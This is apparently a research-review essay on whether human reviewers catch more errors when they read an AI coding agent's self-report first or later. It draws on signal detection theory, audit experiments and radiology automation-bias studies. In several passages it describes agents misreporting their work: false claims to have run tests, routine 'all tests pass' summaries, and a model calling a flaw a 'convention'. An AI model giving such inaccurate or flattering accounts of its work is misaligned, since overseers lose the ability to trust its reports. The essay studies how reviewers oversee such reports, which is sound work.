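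Reviewers who check less may be behaving sensibly. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing one of the agent's claims takes five minutes and that missing a false one wastes an hour later. If 5% of such claims are false, skipping the test loses three minutes on average, so the reviewer should skip it. If 10% are false, skipping loses six minutes on average, so the reviewer should test. A reviewer who skips the test at the 5% rate will miss every false claim of this kind but still save time on average. An experiment that counted only missed errors would record this as automation bias.

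For this to work, the reviewer has to know how often this agent is wrong on this sort of task, and the rates on GitHub differed about twentyfold between agents. The reviewer also has to keep using that knowledge after reading the report. An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests this is difficult. They told people that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse, and asked for the chance that a member was an engineer. With no other information, people correctly answered 70% or 30%. After reading a description of one member that had no bearing on his profession, they answered 50% in both cases.

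A routine report can be nearly as uninformative as the description of Dick. Suppose a reviewer knows that 80% of an agent's work is sound, and the agent writes "implemented and tested" for 95% of its sound work and 90% of its faulty work. Reading those words should raise the reviewer's confidence that the work is sound from 80% to about 81%. A reviewer who becomes nearly certain has relied on the report instead of the agent's record.

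Agreement among an agent's own documents adds little further evidence that its work is correct. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people are more confident when their pieces of information agree, although the pieces often agree because they overlap. The plan, the commit messages and the final description all come from one agent, which may have repeated the same mistake in each.

### Separating poorer judgment from greater readiness to accept

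A reviewer will find fewer errors if they check less because reports are usually right, or if the report has misled them about what the code does. Signal detection theory helps distinguish these two causes, as long as the experiment includes sound work as well as faulty work.

The theory assumes that each artifact leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty artifacts cause more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, because some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. The reviewer rejects an artifact when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

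d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are again the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The first number, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion that faulty work causes and the average that sound work causes. The second, c, shows where the criterion lies relative to the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a positive c means a leaning towards "no", which here means "no fault".

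Here are two invented groups of reviewers:

| Group | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld report | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Report-first | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.25 | −1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The report-first group catches a third fewer of the faulty artifacts than the withheld group, but tells good work from bad almost exactly as well. Reviewers who read the report first need more suspicion before they complain, so they miss more faults but also wrongly reject sound work less often. With equal numbers of faulty and sound artifacts, the withheld group judges 75% of them correctly and the report-first group 68%. Wixted (2026) warns in *Signal Detection Theory* against interpreting a difference like that as a difference in ability.

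Which group is more useful depends on how common faults are. Among 100 artifacts with 20 faulty ones, the withheld group would miss 8 faults and wrongly reject 8 sound artifacts, for a total of 16 mistakes. The report-first group would miss 12 faults and wrongly reject about 3 sound artifacts, for a total of about 15. If missing a fault is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting a sound artifact, the weighted totals are 32 and about 39, and the withheld group is clearly better.

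When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is c = ln(sound ÷ faulty) ÷ d′. With 80 sound artifacts, 20 faulty ones and a d′ of 1.5, the best c is about 0.92. A c of 1.00 is therefore nearly ideal for that mix, but far too lenient if half the work is faulty. Experimenters often plant faults in half of their materials to save time, so a participant who follows habits from ordinary work will look careless.

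The right remedy also depends on whether self-reports change c or d′. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a change in the criterion, c. This finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were getting worse at telling good items from bad. Similarly, if self-reports only raise c, an organisation could leave them visible and tell reviewers how often the agent's work is faulty, or ask for a stricter standard. If self-reports lower d′, as one would expect from narrowed attention or the curse of knowledge, a stricter standard would mostly add false alarms, and the organisation would have more reason to change what reviewers see first.

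However, a higher c does not prove that the reviewer has made a sensible choice. If reading a confident report makes all work look somewhat better, and so lowers suspicion of faulty and sound work by the same amount, the calculated c rises just as it would if the reviewer had decided to be more lenient.

The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and sound work. Reviewers' confidence ratings can test this assumption, but plain accept-or-reject answers cannot. A perfect score makes z infinite, so Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives a conventional fix that would count 20 detections out of 20 as 19. The false alarm rate makes sense only when reviewers judge whole artifacts. When a reviewer lists separate problems in one long code change, there is no definite number of places where a false alarm could have occurred.

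### A worked example

Signal detection measures how well reviewers find faults that all of them could find, so it leaves out the false claims that a reviewer without the report can never catch. Consider an invented set of 100 discrepancies that includes both kinds of error. Of these, 40 are false claims that show up only when the reviewer compares the report with the evidence, such as a claim to have run tests, and 60 are defects visible in the artifact. Suppose reading the report first cuts detection of the visible defects from 60% to 40%, and that anyone who sees the report catches 70% of the false claims.

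| Condition | False claims found (of 40) | Visible defects found (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-first | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Withheld report | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Delayed report | 28 | 36 | 64 |

In this example, reading the report first makes the reviewers miss 12 visible defects. Withholding the report is still the worst of the three choices, because they then miss 28 false claims.

Withheld review would have to find more than 52 of the 60 visible defects, or 87%, to beat report-first review. That is over twice the 40% that report-first reviewers find, and anchoring would have to be remarkably strong to explain the difference.

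The result depends on the mix of discrepancies. With the same detection rates, reviewers catch more discrepancies without the report if false claims make up 22 or fewer of the 100, and Gong and colleagues found that this mix varies widely between agents. The result also depends on how much harm each discrepancy does. In the original mix, withholding the report is better if a visible defect does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false claim (28 ÷ 12). That seems quite possible for a payment system, because a false claim to have run the tests does no harm when the code happens to work.

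Delay does best here partly because the example assumes that reviewers keep everything they found at the first look, but they may drop some findings after reading the report. For example, a developer who has noted that orders for zero items go through might read the agent's confident account of the check, decide that zero must be allowed for some reason, and delete the note. If reviewers drop a third of their 36 correct findings this way, the total falls to 28 + 24 = 52, and delay does no better than report-first review.

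Research on advice suggests that people may be more stubborn than that. Röseler and colleagues note that participants in such studies typically give too little weight to information from others. Stubborn reviewers would keep their correct findings, but they would also keep their false alarms even when the report contains a good explanation. They might also read the report less carefully because they have already made up their minds. Delaying the report can still work as well as report-first review despite a fair amount of this. If reviewers keep all 36 findings, they need to catch only 16 of the 40 false claims, or 40%, to match it.

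Reviewers find 64 discrepancies when they delay reading the report, 23% more than the 52 they find when they read it first, but delaying also takes extra time. If it takes more than 23% longer, a team with more work than it can review would find more discrepancies per hour by reading the reports first.

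## Audit experiments on when the auditor sees the client's figure

Financial auditors were checking self-reports long before anyone reviewed the work of AI agents. A company's managers state what it earned and what it owes. An outside auditor tests those statements, knowing that most are roughly right and that the managers want the auditor to agree. Accounting researchers have therefore compared reviewers who see a claim before forming a view with reviewers who see it afterwards.

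Audits are a close but imperfect parallel to agent review. A reviewer can study a code change without reading its description, but in an audit the client's figure is both the claim and the thing the auditor has to judge. Researchers can delay showing the figure but can't withhold it to the end, because an auditor can't approve a figure without seeing it. Until they see it, auditors study other evidence of what it should be.

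### Expectations and circular reasoning

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. It allows auditors to test an amount the company recorded by comparing it with their own expectation, a test that PCAOB (2024) calls a substantive analytical procedure.

Suppose the online shop reports sales of $1.20 million for the year. It sold $1.00 million the year before, and the warehouse shipped 8% more parcels this year, so an auditor might expect $1.08 million. If the auditor has decided to investigate any difference above $60,000, they will investigate this gap of $120,000. Now suppose the auditor reads the $1.20 million figure first. They may remember that the shop raised some prices, decide that 15% growth sounds about right, and expect $1.15 million. The gap is then only $50,000, which is below the threshold, so they don't investigate.

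This check is circular in the way Pike and colleagues warn about, because part of the auditor's expectation came from the figure it was supposed to test. They note that auditors usually have access to the client's figure from the start.

Pike and colleagues summarize five studies, published between 1982 and 1999, in which auditors who could see the client's current figure formed expectations closer to it. This held regardless of which way the accounts were moving and how much data from earlier years the auditors had. Telling auditors how to form an expectation did not remove the effect. But in three of the studies, auditors with skewed expectations asked for further information just as often as the others. The researchers never supplied that information, so they could not tell whether skewed expectations lead auditors to miss errors.

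### What auditors found when they investigated

Pike and colleagues recruited 61 auditors at a training course that one of the four largest audit firms ran for the senior staff who lead audit teams. Two did not complete the task, and the other 59 had about four years' experience on average.

The case came from a real audit. A manufacturer reported a gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) of $20.026 million, up 15.3% on the previous year. The correct figure was $1 million lower because management had valued the company's goods at standard costs, which are set in advance, and had failed to adjust them to what the company actually spent.

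All the auditors received background on the company, three years of audited accounts and some financial ratios, and used these to estimate the current year's gross profit. While making the estimate, 31 randomly selected auditors also had the current year's unaudited figures, and the other 28 did not. All the auditors then received the figures and learned that the manager in charge of the audit considered the change in gross profit significant and wanted it investigated.

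The auditors received five possible causes to investigate. Two were innocent (cheaper raw materials, and a shift towards more profitable products). The other three were errors: purchases recorded in the wrong period, misallocated administration costs, and the outdated standard costs. Each cause came with the result of one audit test, which made the cause more or less likely but did not prove it or rule it out. The auditors ranked the tests by relevance, picked the likeliest cause, and rated the reported profit from 1 ("materially misstated") to 10 ("reasonably stated").

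| | Saw the figure first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 31 | 28 |
| Average expectation | $19.7 million | $18.1 million |
| Average gap from the reported figure | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Rating before investigating | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Ranked the test of standard costs as most relevant | 6 (19%) | 16 (57%) |
| Blamed any of the three errors | about 35% | about 85% |
| Identified the true cause | 12.9% | 53.6% |
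| Rating after investigating | 6.2 | 5.1 |

The auditors who estimated first were about four times as likely to find the true cause: 15 of 28 found it, compared with 4 of the 31 who did not estimate first. These groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 19 to 63 percentage points, and even a 19-point difference would matter to anyone responsible for reviews.

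Estimating before seeing the client's figure did not produce better estimates. The correct gross profit was $19.026 million. On average, the auditors who had seen the client's figure were about $0.7 million too high, and those who had not were about $0.9 million too low. A study that measured only the accuracy of the estimates would have slightly favoured showing the figure first. The auditors who estimated first probably benefited from having a large gap to explain between their estimate and the client's figure, and from being more open-minded about the explanation.

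The auditors who had seen the figure rated the innocent causes as more likely than the errors, at 6.6 against 4.7 on a ten-point scale. Those who had estimated first rated the two kinds of cause about equally likely (5.8 and 5.2). The selective accessibility model predicts this pattern, although the model has since been challenged elsewhere. Six of the auditors who had seen the figure ranked the test of standard costs as the most relevant, but only two of the six blamed standard costs. Of the 16 who had estimated first and ranked that test top, 14 blamed standard costs. These subgroups are tiny, but they suggest that having the right evidence is not enough for auditors to identify the cause.

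The experiment included no company with correct accounts, so it provides no false alarm rate. This is a serious gap, because the auditors who estimated first may simply have been more suspicious. If the client had reported the correct figure of $19.026 million, these auditors' average expectation would still have differed from it by $0.9 million, nearly as much as if there had been a real error of $1 million. Some of them would presumably have looked for a mistake that didn't exist.

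Greater suspicion does not seem to explain the whole difference. An auditor who suspected an error but had no idea which one would be right about one time in three. Among auditors who blamed an error, about 4 of the 11 who had seen the figure picked the right one, which is no better than guessing, compared with about 15 of the 24 who had estimated first. The samples are too small to settle the point, but the pattern looks more like better judgment than a greater readiness to suspect errors.

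The final ratings are less encouraging. After investigating, the auditors who had estimated first rated the client's figure at 5.1, close to the middle of the scale, even though about 85% of them had just blamed an error for the change. This was more favourable than their rating of 4.3 before the investigation. The remaining difference between the groups is about one point, less than half the original difference, and is significant at the usual level only if the test counts just differences in the predicted direction. Pike and colleagues did not ask whether the auditors would have made the client correct the accounts, so it is unclear how many of the errors the auditors found would have been fixed.

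Applied to agent review, the experiment compares reading the report first with reading it later. No group worked without ever seeing the client's figure. The auditors also had help that reviewers of agents' work seldom get. They had no time limit, they had been told that the figure needed a closer look, and their list of five possible causes included the right one. Pike and colleagues suspect that auditors who had to think of causes themselves would do worse after seeing the figure, because most of their ideas would support it. Time pressure could instead shrink the difference between the groups, by leading auditors who had estimated first to fall back on the client's figure as well.

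A developer can likewise estimate the share of affected orders before reading the agent's figure of 2%. The checkout code has no number to predict, but before opening the pull request, the developer could write down which quantities the new check has to reject, such as zero and anything below. The developer can then compare the code with a list that did not come from the agent.

### When management rates its own problems

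A self-report usually contains judgments as well as figures. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model disclosed that a script counted users of unknown age as zero years old, but called this a "convention". Managers make similar judgments about their companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts. If they find that one employee can both approve and make payments, they must decide whether this is a minor deficiency or a serious weakness, and the auditor must then make the same decision.

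Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, found that knowing management's severity rating changes the auditor's. The design of the experiment also allowed them to examine why. They concluded that the influence was unintentional, meaning that auditors tried to judge independently and failed (the curse of knowledge), rather than deliberately treating management's rating as evidence because managers know the company well.

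Earley and colleagues also tested having auditors separately assess, and write down, how likely the control problem was to affect the financial statements and how large the effect could be. This reduced management's influence, although the auditors still knew management's rating. A developer reviewing the ages recorded as zero could likewise write down how many records are affected and how far they shift the average before deciding whether "convention" is a fair description.

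Managers can also influence auditors by choosing which true information to give them. *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (McCune, 2017) describes an experiment in which practising auditors estimated the costs of a fire at a fictional company. All of them knew the full range of possible costs. Some also received company estimates that covered this range, while others received company estimates clustered near management's preferred total. Auditors who received the clustered estimates were more than twice as likely to approve management's figure.

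Nate Newton, one of the researchers, advises auditors to ask for the information behind management's estimates and to build their own cost scenarios. An agent's report can have the same slant without any false statements, for example if it lists three designs the agent considered, all close to the one it chose.

Another remedy is to change what auditors document. In *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions*, Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) asked some auditors to document the evidence supporting their preliminary conclusion, and others to document the evidence for and against it. Auditors who documented both sides were less dismissive of evidence against management's estimate, interpreted that evidence differently, evaluated a biased estimate better and took better action afterwards.

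The auditors in the study by Pike and colleagues read evidence against the client's figure and mostly failed to use it, but they only had to rank it. The auditors in the study by Austin and colleagues had to write out what counted against their own conclusion. Explaining a piece of evidence probably makes it harder to ignore, which would account for the different results.

The AAA Auditing Section's *Auditing Section Newsletter* (2026) summarises two newer experiments on how auditors think, though neither tested the timing of management's claim. Hummel and colleagues gave 284 practising auditors a risk assessment, with the information in text and tables or in graphics. In both formats, auditors who deliberated documented significantly more risks and controls than those who worked by intuition, but took longer. Holman, Commerford and Kinserdal found that a period of unconscious thought, without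 deliberate analysis, helped less experienced auditors recognise a pattern of bias in management's estimates. More experienced auditors did equally well either way. Deliberation seems useful for listing separate problems, and a break may help auditors recognise a pattern spread across many numbers.

### An estimate that came too early

Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence*, studied accounting estimates, which are figures that nobody can know exactly, such as the eventual cost of a lawsuit. Managers often have a preferred figure and try to persuade the auditor to accept it. The researchers found that an auditor's own estimate works better when the auditor makes it after hearing from management, the opposite of what the 2013 experiment would suggest.

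Auditors were less susceptible to management's case when they made their own estimate after hearing it, but remained susceptible when they made their estimate beforehand. The published version, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence*, reports the same results, and both versions attribute them to recency.

*Professional skepticism and auditor judgment*, by Koehler and Yankova, defines recency bias as the tendency to put more emphasis on the information presented last. An auditor who estimates a lawsuit's cost at $5 million and then hears management argue for $3 million makes the final judgment with management's argument fresh in mind. If the auditor hears the argument before making an estimate, they remember their own work best.

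Fitzgerald and colleagues ran a further experiment in which auditors made no estimate of their own. The pattern reversed, and the information that came first had more influence. They interpret this as auditors switching to a different way of processing the information.

These findings complicate the case for delaying an agent's report, because a report read last may persuade the reviewer to drop a correct finding. They also suggest that reading the report first does less harm if the reviewer then does some independent work, such as estimating the number of affected orders from the records. A reviewer who reads the report and only looks over the code is more like the auditors who made no estimate, who gave the most weight to what they heard first.

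### Can both findings be right?

In both experiments, auditors made an estimate either before or after learning the figure the client wanted to report. Estimating first was clearly better in one experiment and worse in the other, but the experiments differed in other ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One such difference is the task. The manufacturer's accounts contained a mistake with a definite cause, and an auditor who had estimated first had a $1.9 million gap to explain. The likely cost of a lawsuit is a matter of judgment, so an auditor who estimated $5 million may honestly find $3 million defensible too. An early estimate may protect the auditor only when the client's figure clearly conflicts with it. If so, delaying the agent's report should help reviewers more with catching the missing check for zero than with judging whether the agent's design was good.

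The researchers also measured different outcomes. Pike and colleagues got their most striking result when they asked auditors to find the cause of a change, while Fitzgerald and colleagues measured how far management influenced the auditors' judgment. The closest measure to that in the 2013 experiment is the rating of the client's figure, where estimating first had a much smaller advantage. The auditors who had estimated first even moved towards the client between their two ratings, as the recency explanation would predict. But they had also read more evidence by the second rating, including some that favoured the innocent causes, so recency may not be the reason.

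The experiments also differed in what the auditors heard last. In the 2013 experiment, both groups finished by reading the same five test results, and the last message about the client's figure came from a manager who thought the change needed investigating. Recency would therefore not have inclined either group to side with the client. The client's figure was also only a number in a set of accounts, whereas the working paper by Fitzgerald and colleagues describes what management supplied as a "persuasion tactic". An agent's closing summary usually combines a few facts with an argument that the work is finished.

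Most plausibly, an early estimate helps reviewers search for errors but does not keep a persuasive later account from swaying their final verdict. That would explain how auditors could find an error and still rate the figure as fairly reasonable. No experiment with auditors has tested this directly. A direct test would have to vary when auditors see management's account, include both a clear error and a disputed judgment, and record what the auditors found separately from what they decided.

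If this interpretation is right, the notes a reviewer makes before reading the report deserve more weight than the opinion they give afterward. An experiment on agents' reports could miss the benefit of delaying the report entirely if it recorded only the final decision, and could exaggerate that benefit if it recorded only the errors reviewers found at first look.

### What auditing standards require

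US auditors work under AS 2305, a standard in the *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (PCAOB). Under it, an auditor gains assurance when recorded amounts agree with expectations "developed from data derived from other sources". The expectation must be precise enough to reveal differences that could be material misstatements. When planning the test, the auditor considers how large a difference to accept without further investigation.

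If the difference is larger than that, the auditor may ask management to explain it but should normally corroborate the answer with other evidence. When the comparison is the main test of an important claim in the accounts, the auditor should document the expectation and the factors it was based on.

These rules cover what the auditor bases the expectation on, but AS 2305 does not require the auditor to form it before seeing the client's figure. An auditor could comply in good faith by building an expectation from last year's accounts and industry data while already knowing that figure. In the 2013 experiment, the auditors who saw the figure first had this kind of data, and their expectations were still about $1.6 million higher than the other auditors'.

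In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2305 that would have explicitly banned circular auditing, in which auditors base an expectation on the company's amount or on information derived from it (PCAOB, *Substantive Analytical Procedures*). The PCAOB's staff had seen auditors use expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference from the company's figure. In a comment letter, the Center for Audit Quality supported the aim of modernising the standard (CAQ, 2024).

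The PCAOB has not adopted the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (May 2026) reported that the regulator's new leaders had dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists an agenda through November 2026 that does not include analytical procedures. The existing 1989 standard therefore still applies.

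Even the proposed ban would have covered only using the client's figure, not seeing it, so auditors could have complied and still been influenced by the figure without knowing. Pike and colleagues doubt that regulators could simply require auditors to form expectations before looking at any current figures. They call instead for research on aids that direct auditors' attention to the relevant data.

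Similarly, ISA 520, the international standard on analytical procedures, requires the auditor to develop an expectation, evaluate the reliability of the data behind it and decide how large a difference is acceptable, but allows the auditor to look at the recorded figure at any time.

US auditors don't always need to develop their own figure when they check an accounting estimate. The PCAOB staff guide *Audit Focus* lists developing an independent expectation as one permitted approach and testing the company's process as another. An auditor who tests the process starts with management's methods, data and assumptions and looks for faults in them, much as a code reviewer usually works from an agent's description.

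PCAOB standard AS 2401 also requires US auditors who have assessed a fraud risk for a client's estimates to compare the previous year's estimates with actual results, looking for signs of possible bias in management's judgments. Few teams that use AI agents appear to keep a similar record of how an agent's past reports compared with its actual work, though it would show them how far to trust the next report.

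The PCAOB's standards include one procedure that withholds the client's figure from the customer asked to confirm it. To check what a customer owes the company, an auditor can write to the customer. The letter can state the amount and ask whether the customer agrees, or it can leave a blank for the customer to fill in. In AS 2310, the PCAOB recognises that a blank form may provide more reliable evidence, but warns that fewer customers may reply because filling in the amount takes more effort. The auditor may then have to check more balances in some other way.

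## Medical reading experiments on automation bias and second opinions

Many radiologists now see a computer's assessment of an X-ray or scan while forming their own. Researchers have used this setup to test how a wrong assessment affects trained readers. Their image sets usually include healthy patients, so they can count false alarms as well as missed disease. Pike and colleagues could not count false alarms by their auditors, because all the accounts in the case were wrong.

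In these experiments, as in agent review, the reviewer receives a judgment before or while examining the evidence and makes the final decision. A radiologist who sees "no sign of cancer" beside a mammogram is in much the same position as a developer who reads "the checkout now rejects all invalid orders" above forty lines of code.

Unlike an agent's report, which describes the agent's own work, a medical AI system's output is a judgment about an image of a patient. A radiologist who never sees that output misses an opinion, but doesn't miss any claims about testing or procedure that they needed to check. Hiding the output therefore does less harm in medicine than in agent review. Medical AI also gives different answers for different patients, whereas many agents report success at the end of nearly every task.

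### Readers who followed wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that the researchers presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in this table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

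| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower on mammograms with wrong suggestions than on mammograms with right ones. Nobody rated any mammograms without a suggestion, so this gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists could have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they could have rated only 40% correctly, right suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

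The figures also show how well the radiologists could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, which is close to what a reviewer of an agent's work has to do. Inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. They may have rejected more of the wrong ones but chosen another incorrect category, but their disagreement was hardly a useful sign of an error. The very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones. Copying every suggestion would have given the correct rating for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 62% on those 40 and the very experienced about 71%.

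*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* did include unaided reading. Without AI, the optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of 300 responses. Agreement was 75% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw its segmentation, an image marking the structures it had identified. The drop from 81% to 75% is weak evidence because it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded three cases of one eye condition. The further drop is more interesting for agent review. If a supporting image makes a doubtful diagnosis more convincing, a long walkthrough of a code change might do the same for doubtful code.

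Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The radiologists were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel. Half of the scans had a false AI mark, usually on a harmless loop or a widened branch that looked like an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct examples to build trust, then told them to examine the AI's marks before the original images. Of the radiology experiments here, this is the closest to report-first review.

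The readers rated how likely an aneurysm was at each false mark, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". This table compares the same readers at the same places without and with AI. Specificity is the share of patients without an aneurysm whom the reader correctly cleared, or one minus the false alarm rate.

| Experience (three readers each) | Falsely marked places rated certainly clear | Aneurysms found | Specificity |
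|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 → 7 of 30 | 69% → 100% | 81% → 66% |
| Moderate | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 | 97% → 97% | 70% → 79% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 → 19 of 30 | 94% → 97% | 88% → 94% |

The inexperienced readers gained the most from the AI and were also the most easily misled by it. With AI they found every aneurysm, but they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false marks, up from 9. Their loss of specificity was not statistically significant, and each group had only three readers. Still, the pattern is worrying for agent review, because the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to trust agents most in programming languages they didn't know.

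Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI mark even if they doubted it, in case of a lawsuit. A study that recorded only their recommendations would count them as misled even though their own view of the scan had not changed. The same could happen with an agent's work if a developer privately doubts a change but accepts it because the agent reported that the tests pass and nobody could blame them for relying on that report.

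All nine readers were faster on average with AI, taking 136 seconds per scan compared with 179 without it. Many assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and were not very worried about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The experiment was not designed to test that assumption, because Kim and colleagues chose scans based on the software's true and false marks.

### When the AI finds nothing

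An agent's report on its own work seldom describes a fault that isn't there and more often omits a real one, so the most relevant medical evidence is about what readers do when the AI flags nothing.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used 758 mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Two of three radiologists read each mammogram, then discussed it if either had flagged it. The radiologists read the whole set without AI, and again six weeks later with an AI system's scores and marks. The system alone flagged only 69% of the cancers, because its threshold suited ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

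With AI, the radiologists' detection rate fell from 81% to 75%. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had previously missed. Individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious, and 57 of the 168 were of women who had cancer. Readers most often changed an assessment to clear when they had noted only a mild suspicion. A developer might similarly drop a vague doubt about a line of code after reading a report that mentions no problem.

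But the false alarm rate fell much further, from 33% to 14%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and c from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts and less ready to call anything suspicious. Their total errors fell from 196 to 148. Still, most people would consider missing a cancer much worse than recalling a healthy woman, so the drop in false alarms may not have justified the additional missed cancers.

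The session with AI always came second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Three radiologists are also too few to represent the profession.

### How wrong advice and better results fit together

The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists with AI did not find more cancers simply by recalling more women.

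Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that the AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

This doesn't contradict the experiments with wrong suggestions. They measured what happens when the AI is wrong, and researchers made it wrong often so that they would have enough cases to study. The trial measured the result over all women, for most of whom the AI was presumably right. Suppose a share p of suggestions is right, and readers are correct in a share r of cases after a right suggestion and a share w after a wrong one. Then:

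accuracy with AI = p × r + (1 − p) × w

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right (r = 0.797) and 19.8% when it was wrong (w = 0.198). Assuming they would be right 60% of the time on their own, the suggestions improve their overall accuracy if more than 67% of the suggestions are right, since (0.60 − 0.198) ÷ (0.797 − 0.198) = 0.67. If 95% are right, accuracy rises to about 77%, but the radiologists still misread four out of five mammograms with a wrong suggestion. With a very accurate system, w might fall further, because readers who rarely catch an error have little reason to keep looking.

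The trial also tested a whole procedure rather than the effect of seeing an AI opinion. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas. Some of the benefit may have come from focusing the radiologists' time on the women at highest risk. A team could copy that part without showing reviewers an AI opinion, for instance by assigning a second reviewer to the agent's riskiest code changes.

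It is doubtful how much of this benefit carries over to self-reports. The AI helped in Sweden because its output differed between women with cancer and women without it. An AI that declared every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time in a screening programme like this one, but it wouldn't help radiologists find cancer. An agent's routine "done, all tests pass" is nearly as uninformative, though a report that lists a failed test could help.

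Sánchez also found that AI support helped doctors with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out from a patient's history what could be wrong. In the review's only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Some parts of code review, such as spotting a missing check, are like detection, but working out whether a change does what the shop needs is closer to diagnosis. The trial also suggests that people can fail to benefit from good advice, which is a different problem from following bad advice.

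### Judging first or seeing the AI's answer first

The radiologists in the Swedish trial looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks on it. Radiologists call this using AI as a "second reader", and many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. This is the medical equivalent of a delayed report. But both groups in the trial looked at the images first, so the result can't show whether the order mattered.

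Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, directly tested the effect of when reviewers see an AI's answers, using 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, with a median of nine years in both. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding, and a red triangle appeared beside the name of any finding rated 60% or more. The reference answers were the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

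| | AI from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 8% | 9% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% |

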